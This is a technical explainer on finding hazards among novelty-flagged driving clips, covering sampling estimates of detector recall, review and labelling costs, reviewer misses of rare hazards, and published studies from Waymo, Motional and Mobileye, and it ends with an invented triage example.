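Embacher and colleagues measured how well software can find rare things that a person asks for by name. For each class, they checked as many top results as there were correct images, so a perfect search would score 100%. The best method without training on their dataset averaged 17.9%, which means more than four in five results were wrong. It returned ambulances in searches for medical staff and dirty windscreens in searches for fog. But the share of wrong results isn't the share of benign flags, because even a correctly retrieved picture of a dog may show a car driving past it safely.

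A safety driver's takeover from the software is another kind of flag. An engineer can then simulate what the car would have done without the takeover and check whether it would have hit anything. The share of takeovers that end in simulated contact is closer to a hazard rate than either figure above, because these flags start with someone's concern about the car's behaviour. It is still a poor guide to novelty flags, since the street may look ordinary and a good safety driver takes over before contact is certain. The share also depends on how the simulated road users react.

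A car's request for remote assistance is a flag from its own software. The car may send one because it is unsure about a route or a right of way, even with nothing unusual in view. If it resolves the situation before anyone answers, an operator might count the request as a false alarm, even though the car may have resolved it wrongly. In the Austin school bus incident, the remote assistant gave the wrong answer, so a log that marked the request as resolved would have hidden a hazard.

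To measure the benign share directly, an operator would have to judge a random sample of novelty flags against a stated definition of hazard. At a precision of 0.19%, the sample must be large, because a reviewer of 1,000 flags would expect to see about two hazards and have a 15% chance of seeing none.

### Counting what the detector missed

Reviewing flagged clips can measure a detector's precision but not its recall. In the example of a million clips, the operator can find the 95 flagged hazards by watching all 50,090 flagged clips, but that review doesn't show whether the other 949,910 clips contain 5 hazards or 5,000. To measure recall, someone also has to review clips that the detector didn't flag.

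Embacher and colleagues had people inspect every image for this reason, including images that an automatic search would have discarded. Selecting images beforehand could have removed the hardest examples, and recovering them would have required labelling the discarded images. Fleet operators can't inspect every clip, but they can review a random sample. If reviewers watch n randomly chosen unflagged clips and find no hazard, the share of unflagged clips that contain a hazard is below about 3 / n with 95% confidence. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, where p is that share.

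| Unflagged clips watched, none hazardous | Hazards that could remain | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,850 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 285 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 28 | 77% |

After watching 10,000 clips without finding a hazard, the operator couldn't rule out that the detector misses three-quarters of all hazards. If reviewers wrongly call one harmless clip in 1,000 hazardous, a sample of 100,000 will produce about 100 false hazards and, in this example, probably at most one real one. Every apparent hazard therefore needs a second check.

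Sampling more heavily just below the threshold leaves most of the uncertainty about missed hazards in place, though it may well find more hazards per clip. Suppose 50,000 unflagged clips have scores just below the threshold and about 900,000 score lower. If reviewers watch 10,000 from each group and find one hazard near the threshold and none below, the estimate for the group near the threshold is five hazards. The low-scoring group could still contain 270. Clips of half-hidden pedestrians on ordinary streets are likely to be in that group.

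A second, unrelated search can also help estimate the novelty score's recall. Suppose a search for hard braking finds 40 hazards, and the novelty score had flagged 38 of them. If the two searches miss hazards independently, the novelty score's recall is about 38 / 40, or 95%. The estimate will be too high if both tend to miss the same scenes. For example, when a detector misses a pedestrian between parked cars, the street looks familiar and the car doesn't brake, so neither search selects the clip. A random sample of unflagged clips is as likely to include that clip as any other.

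## What does reviewing and labelling flagged scenes cost, and what does it buy?

In the example of a million clips, reviewers look at about 527 flagged scenes for every one that contains a hazard. Whether an operator can afford this depends mostly on how long each look takes. A quick look is only enough to decide whether a scene needs more work. Some scenes then need diagnosis, to find out why the system went wrong, or full labelling, to record every relevant object for training or testing. Both take much longer, but far fewer scenes need them.

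### Cost per hazard found

If c_look, c_diag and c_label are the costs of these steps for one scene, then

cost per hazard found = c_look / precision + c_diag + c_label

Published times for related tasks vary widely. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that people checking uncertain detections from test drives took at most 4.67 seconds per detection on average. People who scored computer-generated driving videos for *WorldLens* (2025) took about 2 minutes 8 seconds per annotation. For *RoboGaze* (2026), annotators marked the start and end of each event in a robot video and described it. One pass took a median of 5 minutes per clip and, across all clips, about 24 times the length of the video.

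The table shows the looking time per hazard at those speeds, both at the example's precision of 0.19% and at the 8.7% precision that a false-positive rate of 0.1% would give.

| Time per flag | Precision 0.19% | Precision 8.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.67 seconds | 41 minutes | 54 seconds |
| 2 minutes 8 seconds | 18.7 hours | 25 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 44 hours | 58 minutes |

The top row is probably too optimistic for driving scenes, since it covers one detection and not everything else on the street.

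Suppose diagnosis takes four hours (an invented figure) and a full label takes three. At 2 minutes 8 seconds per look, finding, diagnosing and labelling each hazard takes about 26 hours at the lower precision and 7.4 hours at the higher. Going from the higher precision to perfect precision would save less than 25 minutes per hazard, so at that point it makes more sense to speed up diagnosis and labelling.

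### Labels and diagnosis

Annotators for *KITTI-360* (2021) took about three hours to label a batch of roughly 240 frames, or about 45 seconds per image, by labelling the 3D scene once instead of each image separately. Labelling a single street image accurately to the pixel takes about an hour and a half.

Boxes are quicker to label. *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning* (2024) cites about 114 seconds for an experienced annotator to draw one 3D box by hand, and 30 seconds with help from a detector. Annotators for *ToosiCubix* (2025) took 67 to 70 seconds per vehicle, working from a single camera image. With more automation, *Leveraging Pre-Trained 3D Object Detection Models For Fast Ground Truth Generation* (2018) reports 3.7 seconds per car on KITTI and about 6 seconds on recordings from poorer sensors. Automation may save less time on flagged objects, because a detector that draws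 good boxes around ordinary cars may draw a bad one around a flatbed trailer.

*Exploring Diversity-based Active Learning for 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives US market prices of $0.12 per frame plus $0.04 per 3D box. A 20-second clip with 10 frames a second and 30 objects in each frame would then cost

200 × ($0.12 + 30 × $0.04) = $264

At 114 seconds per box, $0.04 per box works out to $1.26 an hour, so the price presumably depends on a lot of automation. How a supplier charges also affects which scenes are worth choosing. When the study counted only frames, not boxes, random selection became a strong competitor to more sophisticated methods.

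Diagnosis is harder to price. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) had AI agents analyse 12 past software incidents on Volvo's driverless mining trucks. For each incident, the agents started with a short ticket, whose timestamp could be minutes late, and a recording of several gigabytes. A team of agents using different methods of fault analysis put the faulty file among its top three hypotheses in 10 cases, at a median cost of $8.69 per incident. A single agent did so in 8 cases, at $0.94 per incident.

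Two human experts then judged the team's explanations. One accepted a top-three hypothesis in 9 cases and the other in only 4. So the computing is cheap, but an engineer still has to decide whether the explanation is right, and engineers can disagree. In one case, the single agent followed a wrong theory written in the ticket. The reason given for a flag could similarly mislead people by suggesting that the unusual object must have caused the error.

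### Reviewers miss rare hazards

The cost formula assumes that a reviewer who looks at a hazard recognises it. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested this with dashcam video. They showed licensed drivers clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed an immediate response. The same drivers missed 18.2% of the hazards when half the clips contained one, and 39.7% when only 4% did.

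In a further experiment, drivers missed 36.6% of hazards when hazards appeared in one clip in ten, and 56.9% when they appeared in one clip in a hundred. Half of these drivers had read a warning that people often overlook rare events, but the warning made no significant difference.

Signal detection theory separates two possible explanations. If H is the share of hazards a person reports and F the share of harmless clips they wrongly report, then

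d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)] / 2

where d′ measures how well the person tells hazards from harmless clips, and c how reluctant they are to report one. Between the 50% and 4% conditions, d′ changed little (from 2.31 to 2.53), while c rose from 0.24 to 0.99 and false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. The drivers could still tell the difference, but they had become much more reluctant to report a hazard.

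This depended on telling the drivers after every clip whether they were right. Without that feedback, they missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones, not a significant difference. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed the data together with ratings of how dangerous each clip looked, and found a small effect even without feedback. With feedback, drivers missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare.

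Fleet reviewers watch longer clips and can replay them, so they should miss fewer hazards, but extra time alone doesn't prevent misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

An unusual object may also distract reviewers from a hazard elsewhere in the scene. For example, a reviewer who spots the dancing dinosaur may well stop looking before noticing the pedestrian behind the van. North Carolina State University's *When you spot one driving hazard you may be missing another* (2019) describes experiments by Robert Sall and Jing Feng on traffic scenes with two hazards.

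Reviewer errors raise the cost per hazard. Let p be the precision of the flags, h the share of flagged hazards that reviewers recognise, and a the share of benign flags that they wrongly send for diagnosis. Then

cost per hazard found = c_look / (p × h) + c_diag × [1 + a(1 − p) / (p × h)] + c_label

With h = 60% and a = 1.4%, as in the experiment with 4% hazards, reviewers spend 31 hours looking for each hazard they find, instead of 19. For each real hazard, they also send about 12 harmless scenes for diagnosis, at four hours each. The total is about 87 hours instead of 26. Real reviewers would have different error rates, but the calculation shows why it is worth having a second person take a quick look before anyone starts a diagnosis.

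Researchers have had little success in reducing misses. *Individual differences* lists seven remedies from earlier work, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. An operator could do this with recordings of known hazards, which would also measure how many hazards its reviewers miss.

### Waymo's rare-example study

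Labels can improve a detector even when the scenes they come from were harmless. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues at Waymo tested which objects are most worth labelling. They gave a vehicle detector the labels for a random 10% of a public set of Waymo recordings and hid the rest. They then used each selection method to choose which 1,268 tracks, about 3% of the remainder, would get human labels. A track is one object followed through a recording, and they counted tracks because labelling tools handle a whole track at once.

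The density method extracts a feature vector x for each detected object and uses a normalising flow, a network that converts x into a vector z with a simple normal distribution. The rareness score is −log p(x), where

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

and the last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x. The ensemble method instead measures how much the confidence scores of five separately trained detectors vary. A filtered version removes hard objects, meaning distant ones and those with few lidar points.

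To check the score, Jiang and colleagues sorted labelled vehicles by rareness into groups, each holding 2% of the vehicles. Recall fell steeply towards the rarest groups, even for a detector trained on all the labels. They also used a length of more than 7 metres as a simpler stand-in for rareness. The table gives average precision, which summarises a detector's precision over all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect detector.

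| How they chose tracks | Large vehicles among them | Average precision, large vehicles | Average precision, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% | 0.355 | 0.873 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 13.7% | 0.353 | 0.869 |
| Ensemble, hard objects removed | 24.6% | 0.478 | 0.886 |
| Density | 30.6% | 0.483 | 0.882 |
| Known error | not given | 0.341 | 0.865 |

The ensemble found five times as many large vehicles as random selection but did no better at improving their detection. Removing the hard objects made a big difference. The known-error method, which used the hidden labels to pick tracks that the detector had got wrong or was unsure about, had the lowest average precision on large vehicles in the table. Jiang and colleagues conclude that it favoured hard objects, which extra labels do little to help.

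This is good evidence that novelty can predict better than error which labels will improve a detector, but it doesn't show that novelty is a better guide to danger. Labelling a half-hidden pedestrian may improve the detector very little, yet engineers may still learn from the scene that the car should slow down beside parked vans.

Size is also a rough proxy for rareness. Choosing the largest predicted boxes gave 0.498 on large vehicles, slightly better than choosing by density, but only 0.865 on all vehicles. Choosing by regret, as Nakamura and colleagues later did for prediction, selects for effect on driving rather than rareness.

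Some of the rarest examples were labelling mistakes. Others were boxes around parts of vehicles, such as a loading ramp, or around a motorcycle underneath a trailer. A reviewer can correct a wrong label with little effort, and the correction may help the detector more than another correctly labelled car would.

A more recent experiment found a smaller benefit. Tsujimoto (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, looked for unusual objects in nuScenes images. Of roughly 10,000 outliers, about 1,000 belonged to target classes such as bicycles and motorcycles, 6,000 belonged to other uncommon classes, and the rest were common objects such as cars. Tsujimoto trained detectors on a fifth of the dataset. Replacing half of that fifth with scenes containing uncommon objects raised mean average precision from 43.3% to 44.0%. Using scenes chosen for bicycles and motorcycles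 instead raised it to 44.7%, and raised precision for bicycles from 7.5% to 11.2%. Both gains in mean average precision are modest. A detector trained on the full dataset reached 56.3%.

### Why keep a scene that the car handled correctly?

A novel scene that was perceived correctly can still be worth labelling by hand, because automatic labels are least reliable on rare objects. In the Waymo study, a strong automatic labeller with no further human help raised the detector's average precision on all vehicles from 0.845 to 0.902, slightly above the 0.895 from labelling everything by hand. On large vehicles, however, average precision was only 0.419, compared with 0.602 from hand labelling. It rose to 0.612 when Jiang and colleagues combined automatic labels with human labels for the rarest 6% of the remaining tracks, with hard objects filtered out.

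The scene may also belong in a test set, because the next software release could mishandle it. Waymo's 2025 school bus failures began with a new release, and earlier recordings of its cars waiting correctly would have been useful for testing that release.

A test set that contains only past failures can't show whether a new detector fails on scenes that the old one handled correctly. Suppose a detector handles 90 out of 100 costume scenes correctly, and engineers keep only the 10 failures. A new detector fixes 8 of them but fails on 15 of the scenes that the old one got right. The number of correct results rises from 0 to 8 on the 10 saved scenes but falls from 90 to 83 on the full 100.

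Labels and simulation time cost money, so not every flagged scene is worth keeping. The first few scenes with someone in a dinosaur costume probably add more than the hundredth. A correct detection with low confidence is worth more than one with high confidence, because a small change in lighting or software could turn the low-confidence one into an error.

### Did the unusual thing affect the driving?

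In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a rubric based on driving behaviour to sort recordings from Motional's vehicles. They took logs that engineers had already filtered and cut them into 30-second clips. They then gave the front-camera images, one per second, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text.

The prompt asks the model to describe the scene and the vehicle's behaviour, list anything unusual, and judge whether it made the vehicle brake, yield, change lanes or otherwise adjust. The model then gives a score:

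- 1–2: normal driving
- 3–4: something unusual that does not materially affect the vehicle's behaviour or safety margin
- 5–6: a clear adjustment by the vehicle, without an immediate conflict
- 7–8: elevated risk that the vehicle has to manage actively, for example by braking hard
- 9–10: an imminent collision or a highly unusual hazard

A dinosaur on the pavement that the car simply drives past should score 3 or 4. Only clips that score at least 5 go to human experts.

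The model assessed more than 100,000 clips, and normal driving made up 44.3% of the scenario types it assigned. Experts confirmed that 81.72% of the clips they received showed significant unusual events. If every confirmed clip ended up in the final dataset of 20,000, the experts reviewed about 24,500 clips, so the filter cut the number they had to review by roughly three-quarters.

The 81.72% isn't the share of clips that show hazards. In the final dataset, 81.3% of clips scored 5 or 6, and only 0.4%, about 80 clips, scored 9 or 10. The 81.72% also doesn't measure how many important clips the model missed, because nobody checked the lower-scoring clips it rejected.

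The rubric has a serious flaw as a way to find perception errors. If the detector misses a pedestrian between parked cars, the vehicle doesn't react, and the lack of a reaction counts against the clip. Asking whether the vehicle should have reacted would work better for this purpose.

Huang and colleagues do something similar later, when they label plausible alternative actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. A model produces the labels, one expert checks them and another audits the result. The model's original answers agreed with the experts' in 76.11% of cases for these alternatives and 84.69% for explanations of what the vehicle actually did. A model can therefore prepare such judgements, but a person still needs to check them.

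### Vision-language filters

Vision-language models can also look for familiar objects in a strange arrangement, which novelty scores tend to miss. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of traffic lights on a truck. The paper's method, SAVANT, prompts a model to describe separately the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather. The model then uses the image and these descriptions to assess whether anything is out of place.

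With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this method reached 90% recall and 87% precision, compared with 62% and 79% for a plain yes-or-no question. The team also used the method to label training images for a much smaller model, and two people reviewed and corrected 5,078 of the labels. The small model then reached 90.8% recall and 97% precision, and took 0.08 seconds per image.

About half the test images contained an anomaly. If only one in 1,000 did, the small model's precision would fall to about 3%. Its training and test labels also came from the same process, so part of its advantage over other models may come from learning what the annotators count as an anomaly.

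*Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) tags driving scenes using several models on one consumer graphics card. A detector first lists every possible object, including very uncertain ones. Three vision-language models check the list against the images, and another language model merges their reports. On 108 difficult frames that a person had checked, the system had a precision of 0.712 and a recall of 0.966 for tags such as construction or bad weather. Searching the dataset's existing scene descriptions gave a precision of 0.406 and a recall of 0.602.

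The system takes about a minute per frame and uses about $0.85 of electricity per 1,000 frames. Checking one frame from each of the example's 50,090 flags would cost about $43 in electricity but take one card 35 days. The tags describe what is in the scene, but the system's risk ratings are less reliable. In one case, it correctly identified a large dumpster blocking the lane but initially rated the risk at 3 out of 10. An operator who discarded every scene with a low risk score would have lost that one.

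Careful analysis is slow, so it makes sense to run cheaper searches first. *Scaling world understanding for autonomous systems without equivalent cost scaling* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), General Motors' own account, reports that the company computes searchable features for all detected objects at under $1 per million. A text query then retrieves candidates, and only those go to an expensive vision-language model. The account gives no figures for how many relevant scenes this process misses.

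Those misses add up. If a novelty score keeps 95% of hazards, a vision-language filter keeps 90% of the rest and reviewers recognise 60% of what they see, the operator finds

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 51%

of all hazards. The filter reduces the reviewers' workload, but they never get a chance to correct its mistakes unless somebody also samples what it rejected.

### Mobileye's Meteor

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, starts from errors instead of novelty. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes the company's in-house AI agent, Meteor, which tries to find out whether an error is a one-off or part of a pattern. The details that follow are the company's own account.

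1. The agent examines a failure of the current model on the training set and proposes a cause in words. In one example, the model seems to need a visible head, torso and legs before it will recognise a pedestrian.
2. The agent writes search queries for similar cases, such as a torso without visible legs or feet hidden by a car's bonnet.
3. It retrieves matching scenes from a large index of recordings and picks the most informative ones. If there are too few, a generative model can create more.
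4. The agent tests the driving model on those scenes. If the average error is significantly higher than usual, it accepts the hypothesis and adds the scenes to the training data.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write the goal as

min_θ max_s E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, s for a named type of scene, G(s) for a source of varied examples of it, and ℓ for the error. The agent looks for the type of scene with the highest average error, and training then reduces that error. Averaging over many examples keeps one odd frame or wrong label from steering the whole process.

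Testing whether an error recurs is better than judging it by a single recording, but an error can recur because the scenes are ambiguous. Half-hidden pedestrians will probably produce more errors than average in any detector, and the Waymo study suggests that labelling more of them may bring little improvement. A fairer test would compare their error rate with that of other pedestrians who are equally hard to see.

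The method also depends on the agent describing the problem in words, and on labels that reveal the original error. Mobileye has not published how many hypotheses the agent proposes, how many it confirms, or how much the resulting training reduces errors. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can calculate the method's cost per hazard found.

### Triage of one flagged scene

In this invented example, a recording from 31 October gets a high novelty score because it shows a person in an inflatable dinosaur costume on a street corner.

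1. The reviewer checks that a dirty lens or sensor fault didn't cause the high score, and that nobody has already reviewed the same event.
2. The reviewer watches the whole clip, then watches it again while ignoring the dinosaur. The car's detector drew a box labelled "pedestrian" around the costume from 45 metres away. On the second viewing, the reviewer notices somebody crouching between two parked cars further along the street.
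3. A stronger labelling system, which can use later frames, confirms that the person was there. The car's detector missed them until the car was 12 metres away. A human labeller checks the position.
4. Engineers run the planner again with the correct objects. It now slows to 20 km/h, whereas the car had passed at 30. Nobody was in its path, so the error did no harm. The engineers then move the crouching person into the lane and keep the late detection. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car would have to brake at 3.7 m/s² from 30 km/h and at 7.1 m/s² from 40 km/h. The second figure is above the 6 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues treat as imminent danger.
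5. The engineers suspect that the detector has trouble with crouching people. They find 150 other recordings of people crouching near parked cars, and 150 of standing people who are equally far away and equally hidden. The detector misses 45 of the crouching people and 12 of the standing ones, so the error recurs and poor visibility doesn't fully explain it.
6. They escalate the weakness and label all 150 crouching scenes. Half go into the training set and half into a test set, with no street in both.

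The reviewer can close the part of the flag that concerns the dinosaur costume once an independent label confirms the detection and the plan stays safe in realistic variations, such as the person stepping off the kerb. If the test set has no similar costume, the scene should be added to it before that part is closed. If the rest of the street had also passed these checks, the reviewer could have closed the whole flag after step 4. A reviewer's impression that nothing went wrong would not have been enough, because the first viewing gave that impression too.

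The case on crouching people stays open until a retrained detector does well on the 75 test scenes without getting worse on ordinary ones. If it misses none of the 75, its miss rate in such scenes is below about 4% with 95% confidence. The engineers must then check that the planner can handle a miss rate that high. They should also record the software version when they close the case, since a new detector or planner could make the same scene hazardous again.
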